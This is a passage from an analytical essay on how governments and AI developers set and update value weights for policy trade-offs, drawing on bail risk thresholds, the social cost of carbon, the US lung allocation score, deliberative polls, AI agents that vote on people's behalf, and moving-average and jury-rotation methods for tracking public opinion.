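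Central banks also rely on their governors' own values, which software lacks. Debelle and Fischer discuss contracts that cut a governor's pay in proportion to inflation. In theory, such a contract produces the best result when the governor dislikes recessions as much as the public does. The contract can leave recessions out because the governor already cares about them. A programmer would have to write every such concern into the software's objective.

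### A weight that changed with elections

The social cost of carbon is closer to a value weight. It is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. American agencies have multiplied it by the tons that a regulation would prevent and compared the total with the regulation's cost. A rule that costs $60 per ton prevented is worthwhile if the social cost of carbon is $89 a ton, but not if it is $8. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces the estimate through three presidencies. The figures are in different years' dollars, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

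| Administration | Dollars per ton | Discount rate | Whose losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $50 (2007 dollars) | 2.5% | The world's |
| Trump, 2019 | $1 to $8 (2016 dollars) | 7% to 3% | Americans' |
| Biden, 2021 | $89 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% | The world's |
| Biden, 2023 | $140 to $380 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% to 1.5% | The world's |
| Trump, 2025 | No official figure | – | – |

The discount rate reduces the value of future harm. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $1 today at a rate of 7%, $52 at 3% and $138 at 2%. Economists base the rate partly on market interest rates, but it also reflects a moral view of what people alive now owe to later generations. Whether to count only American losses or losses worldwide is also a moral choice.

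Scientific updates also raised the estimate. At the same 2.5% discount rate, it rose from $89 in 2021 to $140 in 2023, after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had updated its models. But the disputed choice of discount rate had a bigger effect than the new models. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% raised the 2023 estimate from $140 to $380.

President Trump withdrew the Biden-era estimates of the social cost of carbon on his first day back in office in January 2025. In May, Jeffrey Clark (2025), the White House's acting head of regulatory review, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the cases in which they would need to put a money value on emissions would be "few to none". He justified this by saying that the estimates were too uncertain and would mislead the public. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped to develop the measure,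 told Lisa Friedman of the New York Times that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* agrees with the administration on one narrow point, arguing that money cannot meaningfully capture the benefits of cutting emissions, which applies Berlin's worry about values with no common measure to climate.

When an agency adds up costs and benefits in dollars, leaving out a harm has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reported that the EPA's proposal to repeal limits on power plants put no dollar value on climate damage. The agency issued its final repeal of most of those limits in September 2026, according to *Environmental Protection Agency*, a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO.

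The EPA also left out climate damage when it repealed vehicle emission standards in February 2026, and it estimated that Americans would gain as much as $1 trillion over 25 years. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, an analysis by the environmental research institute Resources for the Future, included climate damage and found a loss of at least $700 billion from the repeal for cars and other light vehicles alone. Climate damage explains only part of the gap, because the institute also counted more of drivers' fuel savings under the standards, while the EPA counted only the first two and a half years of them.

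A number that contains a moral judgment can reasonably change when voters choose a president with different morals. But each president changed it by executive action, without a vote in Congress, and mixed moral and scientific choices in a single figure. A legislature could separate these choices by voting on the discount rate and on whose losses count, and leaving the climate models to scientists. Critics can at least dispute a published figure of $8, whereas an omitted figure is harder to notice.

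### Whether ends and means come apart

The division of labour assumes that people can state what they want without considering how to get it. The economist Tyler Cowen said he would bet against futarchy because he doubted that values and beliefs separate so easily.

One reason for doubt is that the means can raise moral objections of their own. Suppose a council asks software to cut serious crime by 10% at the lowest cost to the budget. The cheapest plan might involve jailing more defendants, tracking the phone of everyone on bail, or questioning teenagers in one neighbourhood every evening. The council's goal doesn't address any of these measures. The council could have the software count each one against a plan, but it would then be voting on the means as well.

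The line between ends and means is blurred even in Hanson's own rules. Representatives who wanted a particular road could write a welfare formula that rewards building it. Hanson would have courts strike down formulas that too directly implement a specific policy, but he would also let the formula count actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. A penalty for each detention fits both descriptions, because it expresses the value of liberty and also favors a specific policy, jailing fewer people.

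The philosopher Henry Richardson raised a deeper objection in *The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard* (2000). He argued that intelligent people revise their aims as they deliberate and discover new options, so a method that fixes the value of everything beforehand leaves no room for intelligence. A council might begin by wanting dangerous defendants in jail. If it learns that most of the crimes it fears happen at night, and that a curfew would prevent many of them, it may realise that it wanted safe streets and had no particular wish to jail anyone. Or it may discover that it objects to confining people at home as well. In either case, the council did not have a complete set of goals to hand over at the start.

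Even a careful list of weights will also leave out cases that its writers did not foresee. A value set in 2019 for the harm of a month in jail would have been far too low in April 2020, when a cell could expose a detainee to COVID-19. Attorney General Barr responded by telling federal prisons to send more inmates home, but software with a fixed weight would have kept recommending jail at the old threshold until someone changed the weight.

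These objections apply more to some policies than to others. A county that wants defendants to turn up for court can safely let software choose between a letter and a text message, because hardly anyone minds which it sends. Interest rates are a harder case, since raising them hurts borrowers and helps savers, but most people still judge them mainly by their results. Detention is the hardest of the three, because people care about the loss of liberty itself as well as the results. Delegating the means works best when voters care almost entirely about results, or when a legislature has already approved a list of acceptable means.

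### A menu of compromises

Software can also help without any weights. It can calculate the Pareto frontier and let elected officials choose from it, as the transplant policymakers did with rules for allocating livers. The frontier doesn't show which option is best, but that is a problem only if the software has to make the decision itself rather than prepare it for a council.

Suppose a county has 1,360 defendants a year. A risk tool puts 20 of them at a 50% risk of committing a serious crime if released, 40 at 25%, 100 at 10%, 200 at 5% and 1,000 at 1%. The expected number of crimes is ten for each group. If detention prevents those crimes, the county has the following options.

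| Policy | Detentions | Expected crimes | Extra detentions per extra crime prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Release everyone | 0 | 50 | – |
| B. Detain at 50% | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| C. Detain at 25% or more | 60 | 30 | 4 |
| D. Detain at 10% or more | 160 | 20 | 10 |
| E. Detain at 5% or more | 360 | 10 | 20 |
| F. Detain everyone | 1,360 | 0 | 100 |

The software has already removed any policy that leads to more detentions and more crimes than another. For example, if a rule that jails everyone charged with robbery would mean 160 detentions and 32 crimes, it would not appear, because policy C has fewer of both. Among the policies that remain, choosing one with fewer detentions means accepting more crimes.

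A council that picks D accepts ten detentions to prevent one more crime but refuses twenty. That choice implies an exchange rate between detentions and crimes without anybody having to name one in the abstract, and the last column makes the rate public.

The menu also allows the learning that Richardson described. Suppose a council member who favours D asks about ankle monitors, and analysts estimate that monitoring the 100 people at 10% risk would prevent half their crimes. The new option has 60 detentions, 100 people on monitors and 25 expected crimes. Neither C nor D beats it on every measure, and the member may now prefer it. Surveys and citizens' assemblies could inform the choice, and the software would then apply the chosen policy until the council reviewed it.

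Whoever prepares the menu has some power over the result. Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that a product attracts more buyers when it is the middle option in a set. An analyst who includes F makes E look moderate, and one who leaves out monitoring hides what may be the best compromise. Menus also become unwieldy as goals multiply, because fewer policies can be ruled out as worse than another on every goal. A council can limit the analyst's influence by letting any member request further options and by publishing the full list with the uncertainty in each estimate. The council would still depend on the analysts for the forecasts.

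### Danaher's argument about comprehension

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher worries about that dependence. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit the decisions that people can make. For a public decision to be legitimate, he thinks, the people it affects must be able to take part in the process and understand the reasons, so that they can object. Good results alone are not enough. If no citizen can follow how software reaches decisions, government may become more effective but less legitimate.

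Futarchy does badly by this standard. A defendant jailed under a market-approved policy would learn only that traders expected the county's score to rise. Hanson says prices need not reveal the traders' reasoning, and he considers this a kindness to voters who enjoy their political illusions. Central banks do better if they have to justify their choices to elected representatives, as Debelle and Fischer wanted.

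A common reply to Danaher is that human decisions are opaque too, since nobody can look inside a judge's mind. That is true, but a judge can give reasons in court, and a defence lawyer can challenge those reasons and appeal the decision. Humans could also review the machine's decisions, but Danaher doubted that reviewers could keep up with systems too complex for them to understand. He also considered improving people's mental abilities and giving citizens technology to watch the government or interpret its systems, but he wasn't confident that any of these would be enough. Citizens can now ask an AI model to explain a government formula, which helps, but they must then trust a second system they can't fully check.

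For bail, the simplest answer is a formula that people can follow. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. A lawyer can check those two facts and explain the score to a client. To contest a detention, the lawyer also needs to know what the threshold is, which officials chose it and what alternatives they rejected. The judge must also have the authority to depart from the recommendation.

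## Ways of collecting the public's priorities

A defendant who asks why the detention threshold is 10% deserves a better answer than "an analyst picked it." An elected council can take responsibility for the number. But candidates rarely campaign on detention thresholds, so council members learn little from an election about which one the public would accept, and they need another way to find out.

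### A vote, a survey answer and a considered judgment

"Public opinion" can mean a vote, a survey answer or a considered judgment, which is a view someone holds after getting information, hearing arguments and having time to reflect. Each gives a different kind of authority to the weight a system assigns to a value.

A vote can give a weight the force of law. Every eligible citizen may take part, and the losers have some reason to accept the result because they had the same say as the winners. But a ballot records little about voters' priorities. In November 2020 California's voters rejected S.B. 10, a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk-assessment tools, by about 56% to 44%. Bail companies and some civil rights groups that distrusted the tools had campaigned against it. Nobody could work out from the result how many detentions Californians would accept to prevent one crime.

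A survey can ask people directly how they would trade liberty against safety, as Stevenson and Mayson's did, but respondents don't authorise anything by answering. Many have thought about it for only a minute. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) describes polls on AI regulation as giving only broad indicators of how the public may judge a proposal. Survey results can still embarrass a council if nearly all respondents reject the trade-off implied by its threshold.

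An informed panel's considered judgment is evidence of what people would want if they had studied the question. Most citizens haven't, so the panel may reach a conclusion that the public doesn't share. The conclusion's authority comes from the panel's reasons, which others can examine, and it is advisory unless a legislature agrees to be bound by it. A county could combine these methods by asking a panel to recommend a threshold, surveying residents to see how far their views differ from the panel's, and leaving the final vote to the council.

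### Assemblies and deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to meet for a weekend. Participants read a briefing on the main arguments, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, question experts, and then answer the same survey again. A citizens' assembly usually lasts longer, and its members write recommendations together.

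Britain's first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994, brought around 300 people together for a weekend to discuss crime. Beforehand, 57% thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime, and afterwards 38% did. Participants also became more protective of suspects' rights. Mike Hough and Alison Park studied follow-up interviews held about ten months later and found that participants were, on average, still less keen on prison than at the start.

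A larger American experiment in 2019, America in One Room, brought together more than 500 registered voters and compared them with a control group that answered the same questions without attending. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on the most divisive proposals. A year later, attendees also voted differently from the control group. This is good evidence that deliberation can have lasting effects, although it does not prove that each of the attendees' new policy opinions lasted.

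Organisers can't turn the Manchester result into a value weight, because the question about prison was partly factual. Someone who learns that prison prevents less crime than they believed may stop supporting it without caring less about safety. To measure D/H, the harm of one detention relative to that of one crime, organisers would have to state the facts ("jailing these ten people would prevent one assault") and then ask whether the policy is worthwhile.

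Random selection is also less representative than it sounds, because many people decline the invitation. Organisers correct for this with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and race. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) replaces the usual pool of people who rate AI responses with panels drawn by a lottery with quotas. The paper acknowledges that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values. A panel that meets the quotas can also miss the people a policy affects most. If 2% of a county's adults have been in jail awaiting trial, a random panel of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none of them.

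Whoever writes the briefing has the same power as the analyst who prepares a menu of policies, though organisers can limit this power by having opposing groups approve the text. Critics of deliberation such as Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young argue that confident, high-status people tend to dominate discussions. Moderators help, but a former detainee may still find it hard to argue with a retired judge.

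Governments have begun to run such panels online. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask about fraudulent online advertisements. It chose 447 volunteers who together resembled the population, and they discussed remedies in small video groups with help from AI. Parliament passed an anti-fraud law a few months later. Taiwan's panel had an easier task than a panel on bail would, because almost everyone opposes fraudulent advertisements.

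### The weights in the American lung score

The best-documented case of public input informing an official formula is the score that ranks American patients for donated lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation under federal oversight, wanted a single score to replace rules that sorted patients into rigid classes, so it had to decide how many points to give each consideration.

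In a survey in the summer of 2020, people compared six considerations two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). A method called the analytic hierarchy process turns such comparisons into percentages. If there were only two considerations, and someone rated urgency three times as important as efficiency, urgency would get 75% and efficiency 25%.

Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reported that 196 people took part, spending an average of eight minutes on the exercise. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% of participants, and patients and family members 31%. Alcorn warned the committee in charge of the score that this was "not a public opinion survey". To keep the professionals from dominating, one version of the results weighted six groups equally, which gave each member of a small group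 more influence than each member of a large one.

The table compares that version with the score the network later adopted and with a 2025 revision. The figures come from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network.

| Consideration | 2020 exercise | Score from 2023 | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
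| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being under 18 | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having once donated an organ | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Efficient placement, mainly distance | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The exercise seems to have most affected the balance between urgency and survival. The old score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after transplant. Every group in the exercise wanted survival to count for more than that, and the general public nearly reversed the ratio, giving urgency 36% and survival 64%. The committee's members had ranked urgency first and survival fourth. The final score gave the two equal weight, much as the participants had. But the exercise was only one influence. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020), members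 met after seeing the results to discuss "exchange rates" between the considerations, and planned to repeat the exercise themselves two days later.

The network also hired researchers to infer the weights in its existing policy from past decisions. They found that distance accounted for 81% of the weight, while participants in the exercise gave it 10%. The 81% is inflated because the researchers compared a patient at the donor's hospital with one more than 4,000 nautical miles away, but distance still outweighed every other factor when they used more realistic distances. An early review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new score.

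Valapour et al. explain that the network built the score from separate parts so that it could adjust the weights as the transplant community's values changed. The 2025 revision instead responded to HRSA's finding that hospitals were increasingly receiving lungs out of the official order. The network's board made an emergency change that raised the weight of efficient placement from 10% to 15% and reduced the other weights in proportion. The full range of the distance scale used to be worth 40% of the full range for waiting-list risk (10 points against 25) and is now worth 64% (15 against 23.6), an increase of more than half.

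Parts of the change were already in effect when HRSA asked for comments. Several doctors and patients wrote that the board had acted in November 2025 against the unanimous advice of its lung committee. Two transplant directors in Tampa warned that older patients with scarred lungs, who often need organs from farther away, could wait longer and die. The board did not ask the public again before changing a weight that the public had helped to set, though it may have had good operational reasons for the change.

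### Models that vote on people's behalf

Asking people about every decision is impractical, so some researchers model each person's views and count the model's predictions as that person's vote. WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, used this method to decide which organisation should get each donation to a food charity in Pittsburgh. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each trained a model by choosing between hypothetical recipients, or wrote a scoring rule themselves. When a donation arrived, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by Borda count. Participants felt that their models represented them, and the process exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been deciding. It helped that the charity was small and its stakeholders knew its work well.

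Language models now let people explain their views in conversation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) gave each person an AI agent that interviewed them and then argued for them in a group of agents, while another model drafted the policy. In early tests with simulated people, the agents agreed at the first opportunity because a well-worded statement satisfied everybody. They kept disagreeing only when they had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. An assembly could just as easily endorse both liberty and safety in a paragraph, so organisers need to ask it for a number or a choice between policies.

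The researchers then ran 5,947 simulated discussions to see what gave an agent influence over the final budget. Agents had more influence when their owners told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences as numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on one company's model rather than another's. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference. If a county used such a system to choose a detention threshold, a campaign group could teach its supporters to instruct their agents to be stubborn and wordy. Limiting how much each agent may say would help against wordiness but do little about stubbornness.

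In the final experiment, 746 Americans tried three methods and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. On average, they gave 7.6 to joining a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 to sending an agent in their place, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI model. They also changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after joining a discussion, compared with 13.9 after sending an agent. Some of this change may reflect people's ordinary inconsistency when they answer a question twice. None of the methods included a discussion with other people, so the experiment can't show whether agents are a good substitute for an assembly. Participants were evenly split when the researchers asked them to compare the two.

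An agent that argues from an interview with its owner represents what the owner thought before hearing the other side. The owner may change their mind after reading the discussion, but the agent will already have argued for their earlier view.

### OpenAI's survey and the reasons behind the answers

AI companies also make rules that trade freedom against safety. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

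Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80% is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the Spec allows several interpretations and the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences may have pulled its rankings towards what people like.

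Two outside summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same decisions by OpenAI. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, regardless of topic or politician, provided the content does not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. Many participants wanted it to allow more political content tailored to particular groups, but it declined because of the risk of mass targeting. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that a September 2025 revision used the survey.

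On both rejected proposals, participants wanted more freedom and OpenAI chose more caution. OpenAI's defence is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who judges one conversation at a time can't see what happens when millions of people make the same request, and OpenAI admits that participants did not weigh one principle against another. But OpenAI chose the requests and the format, and a survey meant to guide a trade-off should show respondents both sides of it.

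A ranking also doesn't show why someone prefers a response. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released participants' reasons from the same study in *CoVal*. After ranking the responses, participants rated six criteria for judging an answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. The cleaned dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. For a request about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, for example, participants wanted evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides, and no hint that poor people are lazy.

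To score a response, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add up the results for the criteria the response meets. A criterion that one person rates +8 is worth 8 points, and one that sixteen people rate +8 is worth 16, so sixteen people count for twice as much as one. Another designer could defend giving the number of raters more or less weight.

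The researchers tested the scores with 982 people, using new responses to 140 of the requests. When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ordering on about three quarters of pairs. They therefore predict a crowd's preferences fairly well but an individual's poorly. Their main advantage is that people can dispute them. If a bail tool's weights came with reasons like "jail costs people their jobs", a council could ask whether each reason was true and whether it was already included in the weight.

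### What summaries leave out

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the dataset with at most four compatible criteria per request. Language models merged similar criteria and helped choose the highest-rated, and people reviewed the results. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion for giving the Islamic context and another for leaving out religious commentary. The short list includes neither. The researchers say the short version often reflects their participants' dominant views. It predicted the crowd's average ranking as well as the full version did, but a test against an average will rarely detect the loss of a minority's view.

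In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), the legal scholar Beth Simone Noveck discusses governments' use of AI to summarise thousands of public comments. She argues that every summary determines what an institution gets to know. She wants summaries to be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and let readers trace each claim to the original comments. She also wants the people summarised to be able to object, and officials to connect what they heard to a decision. An agency could meet many of these requirements by publishing the comments with the summary and listing the views the summary left out.

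Open consultations are also easy to flood. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million, many under the names of people who had not consented, and one college student had generated 7.7 million opposing the repeal. Officials could catch some of the fake comments because the wording repeated, but a language model can now word each one differently.

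Comments from an organised campaign can be sincere. Seventeen lung disease groups signed a letter against the 2025 change to the lung score, and patients repeated the letter's arguments in their own comments. Officials should take such comments seriously as evidence of harm and of how strongly those affected feel, but the number of comments doesn't measure what the public wants. A random sample is harder for a campaign to flood because the people running the consultation choose whom to ask.

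### Whether a company's survey counts as consent

In Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a model trained on those principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for proving that democratic input works and then ignoring it in its products. "Ignoring" is too strong, since Anthropic used a disability rights principle from the experiment in its Claude 3 models in 2024, though the company chose which principle to use.

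OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes to the Spec have come from public feedback, and that staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI also ran a survey, but participants did not approve the resulting changes because OpenAI never showed them the proposals. Such a survey is consultation, and would count as democratic consent only if the people affected had a right to take part and some power to reject the result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public should have a say in a system's objectives and design as well as supply data for it.

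*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) compared several AI-assisted ways of making a group decision. Participants who could neither express their views nor see how the system combined them found the process hollow, while those who could see how others had voted trusted it more. A court or agency that buys a company's model also gets the company's choices about what the model will refuse and how cautious it will be. A survey of the company's users does not give those choices public authority, so the court or agency has to review them itself and answer for them.

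### Limits on the majority's priorities

Better methods show more accurately what most people want, but the majority's wishes may still be unjust to the rest. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, observes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory rules, so a fair process does not guarantee a fair result. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) warns that pooling everyone's preferences into a single model can erase minority views.

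Adding up people's answers can produce the same injustice even if nobody is prejudiced. Suppose that jailing ten men for a month would make each of a city's 100,000 residents slightly safer, and that each resident values the extra safety as much as avoiding five minutes in jail. The residents gain a total of 500,000 minutes, or about 347 days, while the men lose 300 days. A system that adds up considered, honest answers would jail the men, although no resident gains enough to justify a month in jail to the man who serves it.

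Legal constraints can rule out some policies whatever weights the public chooses. For example, the law might forbid the system to recommend jail for anyone below a certain risk, or require it to use the same threshold for every group. If judges alone write these limits, they may impose their own values on everyone else. The usual answer is to put a few limits in a constitution or a statute, where citizens can see and change them, and to leave the rest to ordinary politics.

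The lung score shows why a weight is weaker protection than a constraint. Neeraj Sinha wrote in a comment to HRSA that patients with blood type O received fewer transplants after the new score began in March 2023, and that the network corrected this in September by raising the points for blood type to 5. The 2025 revision gave more weight to efficiency and less to everything else, which cut the points for blood type to 4.72. If a rule had prevented those points from falling below 5, the board would have had to take the extra weight for efficiency from other factors.

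## Updating the priorities as public opinion moves

Participants in the lung exercise gave their answers in the summer of 2020, almost three years before hospitals began using the new score in March 2023. Any value weight ages in this way. The tracking lag is the gap between the priorities in a system and those the public now holds, and it grows when opinion moves and nobody changes the system.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers on fitting AI systems to human values and defines the task as an ongoing process. But repeated updates cost money. If each one requires a new survey and a new model, officials will put it off, and Freedman expects AI developers to do the same. Freedman imagines that researchers had built an AI in 1956, given it the values of the time, and used it as widely as people use language models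 now. We would find its values repressive, but it would still be applying them. This is value lock-in, in which old priorities persist because a system keeps applying or reinforcing them.

### Keeping the dimensions and replacing the jurors

Freedman's three-stage method, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, separates the part of a model that takes a lot of resources to learn from the part that goes out of date.

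In the first stage, developers collect many people's choices between pairs of responses and look for a few shared value dimensions that explain why people choose differently. Each person then needs only one weight per dimension. With K dimensions, person n's score for response i is

R_n(i) = w_n1 × f_1(i) + w_n2 × f_2(i) + … + w_nK × f_K(i),

where f_1(i) is how strongly the response favours dimension 1, and w_n1 is how much the person cares about that dimension. Suppose a bail system has two dimensions, safety and liberty. Broad detention scores +2 on safety and −2 on liberty, while release scores −1 and +1. Someone who weights safety at 2 and liberty at 1 gives detention 2 points and release −1. Someone with the opposite weights gives detention −2 and release 1.

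In the second stage, a language model drafts several possible answers, the jurors' personal models rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes. Adding a near-copy of an existing answer can change the result under Borda count but not under instant runoff.

The third stage keeps the system current. Developers put a small selection of the original questions to new people and work out each person's weights, leaving the dimensions unchanged. The new models join the pool of jurors. A few answers are enough because each juror adds only K numbers. Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons sufficed. A county could recruit new residents every year without rebuilding the system.

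The fixed dimensions are also the method's main weakness. If nobody in the original study cared whether the police could track a defendant's phone, the system may have no dimension for it. Residents who later start to care about phone tracking can't express that through weights on safety and cost, no matter how many new jurors the county recruits.

### A demonstration on three simulated centuries

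Nobody has data on the preferences of future people, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. The simulation used six dimensions from a moral psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the weights for each century by hand. Three quarters of the 16th-century group were traditionalists who weighted authority and purity heavily, while 70% of the 21st-century group were progressives who favoured care and equality. The 20th-century group was half traditionalist and half liberal. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate answers, and two fresh copies of it rated the answers on the six dimensions.

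Each simulated person made 20 comparisons, with some random error. The models fitted to these choices ranked pairs of new answers the same way as the person's true weights 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. These figures measure how well a short questionnaire recovers a simulated person's values, not agreement with any real public.

Juries of 30 then voted on women's rights, marriage and witch trials under four voting rules. Freedman drew each jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner. The four rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when ten jurors came from each of three centuries. On whether women should have the same rights as men, the mixed jury chose a flat refusal under instant runoff and a limited extension of the vote under Borda count. A county that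 keeps old jurors alongside new ones should therefore expect its choice of voting rule to matter more.

Under all four rules, the simulated 20th-century jury most often chose an answer saying that magistrates have a duty to punish witches. This is probably because the simulated jurors have values but no beliefs about facts. An answer that appeals to authority, loyalty and purity scores well with simulated traditionalists, though hardly any real ones in 20th-century Britain or America believed in witches. Votes on bail have the same problem, because support for detention depends partly on whether people believe it prevents crime.

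Freedman acknowledges that the profiles do not come from historical data and that the choices of the single-century juries largely follow from how the profiles were set. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it can't show that the mechanism would follow a real population's opinions.

### How far behind a jury can fall

Freedman also proposes a rule for retiring jurors. In each period the developers recruit N new jurors, and they keep only the jurors from the most recent ω periods, counting the current one. The number ω is the window. If public values move by at most δ per period, then

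distance between jury and public ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ / 2.

The distance is how far, on average, the jurors' values would have to shift for their mix to match the public's. Estimation error comes from judging each juror on a few answers, sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors, and the last term is staleness.

Suppose the window is five years and opinion moves by 2 points a year. This year's jurors are up to date. Last year's are up to 2 points out of date, and those from earlier years up to 4, 6 and 8 points. The average is 4 points, which is (5 − 1) × 2 / 2. A window of eleven years would raise it to 10 points, and a window of one year would reduce it to zero. (Points are only an illustration here, since Freedman measures drift as a distance between two distributions of values.)

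A one-year window eliminates staleness but leaves fewer jurors, so chance affects the jury's make-up more. Adding jurors reduces this sampling error slowly when there are many dimensions. At the rate Freedman expects, halving the error with six dimensions takes more than 32 times as many jurors. Matching the whole mix of public values requires this increase, but a county that needs only the median resident's preferred threshold could manage with far fewer jurors.

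The demonstration did not test this bound, which depends on δ, the most that opinion can move in one period. Nobody knows δ in advance. Opinion may move further in the month after a terrorist attack than it did in the previous ten years, so a guarantee that covers such months would be very loose in ordinary ones. The bound also leaves out any new concern that the fixed dimensions cannot express.

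### The lag of a moving average

A simpler way to follow opinion is to keep a running estimate and adjust it a little each year. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published in July 2026, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant estimates its user's values with a moving average:

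new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × current values.

The learning rate λ is the share of the gap that the assistant closes at each step. If the user's values drift steadily by v per step, the gap grows until the correction, λ × gap, equals the drift. From then on,

tracking lag = v / λ.

The table applies this to a drift of 2 points a year. The last column covers the case where opinion jumps once and then stays still.

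| Learning rate | Lag under steady drift | Time to close half the gap after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 points | 6.6 years |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 3.1 years |
| 0.5 | 4 points | 1 year |

The full lag takes time to build up. Suppose the median resident's preferred detention threshold rises from 20% to 40% over ten years, as people come to care more about liberty. By then, a tool with a learning rate of 0.1 would use a threshold of about 27%, and one with a rate of 0.5 would use 36%. The slower tool would recommend jail for everyone whose risk is between 27% and 40%, although the median resident would now release them. But the faster tool would also react more to brief swings in the polls.

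The lag formula is arithmetic, so it applies to any public system that updates by moving average. The rest of the model is harder to transfer, because a personal assistant serves one person whose values it can observe every day, while a bail tool applies one threshold to everybody and the county learns what residents think only when it asks them. A council can also adopt the latest figure in full once it is satisfied that opinion has really changed, which a moving average cannot do.

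### When opinion reacts to policy

Both methods assume that people's answers show what they value. But in most polls people say whether the government should do more, less or about the same, and their answers depend on what it is already doing. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, write this as

R = P* − P,

where P is current policy, P* is the level of policy that the public prefers, and R is the demand for more. Surveys almost never measure P* itself. R can fall because people have come to want less, or because they have got what they wanted. Political scientists call this the thermostatic model, since a thermostat turns the heating off once the room is warm enough.

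Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, tested the idea on American federal budgets between 1977 and 1991. He measured net support, the percentage of people who said the government was spending too little minus the percentage who said it was spending too much. After he allowed for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union, a 1% rise in the defence budget reduced net support for defence spending by about 2.7 points. For social programmes the effect was only about 0.18 points, and people seemed to react more to total social spending than to spending on each programme. The estimate for crime was also negative but too uncertain to rely on.

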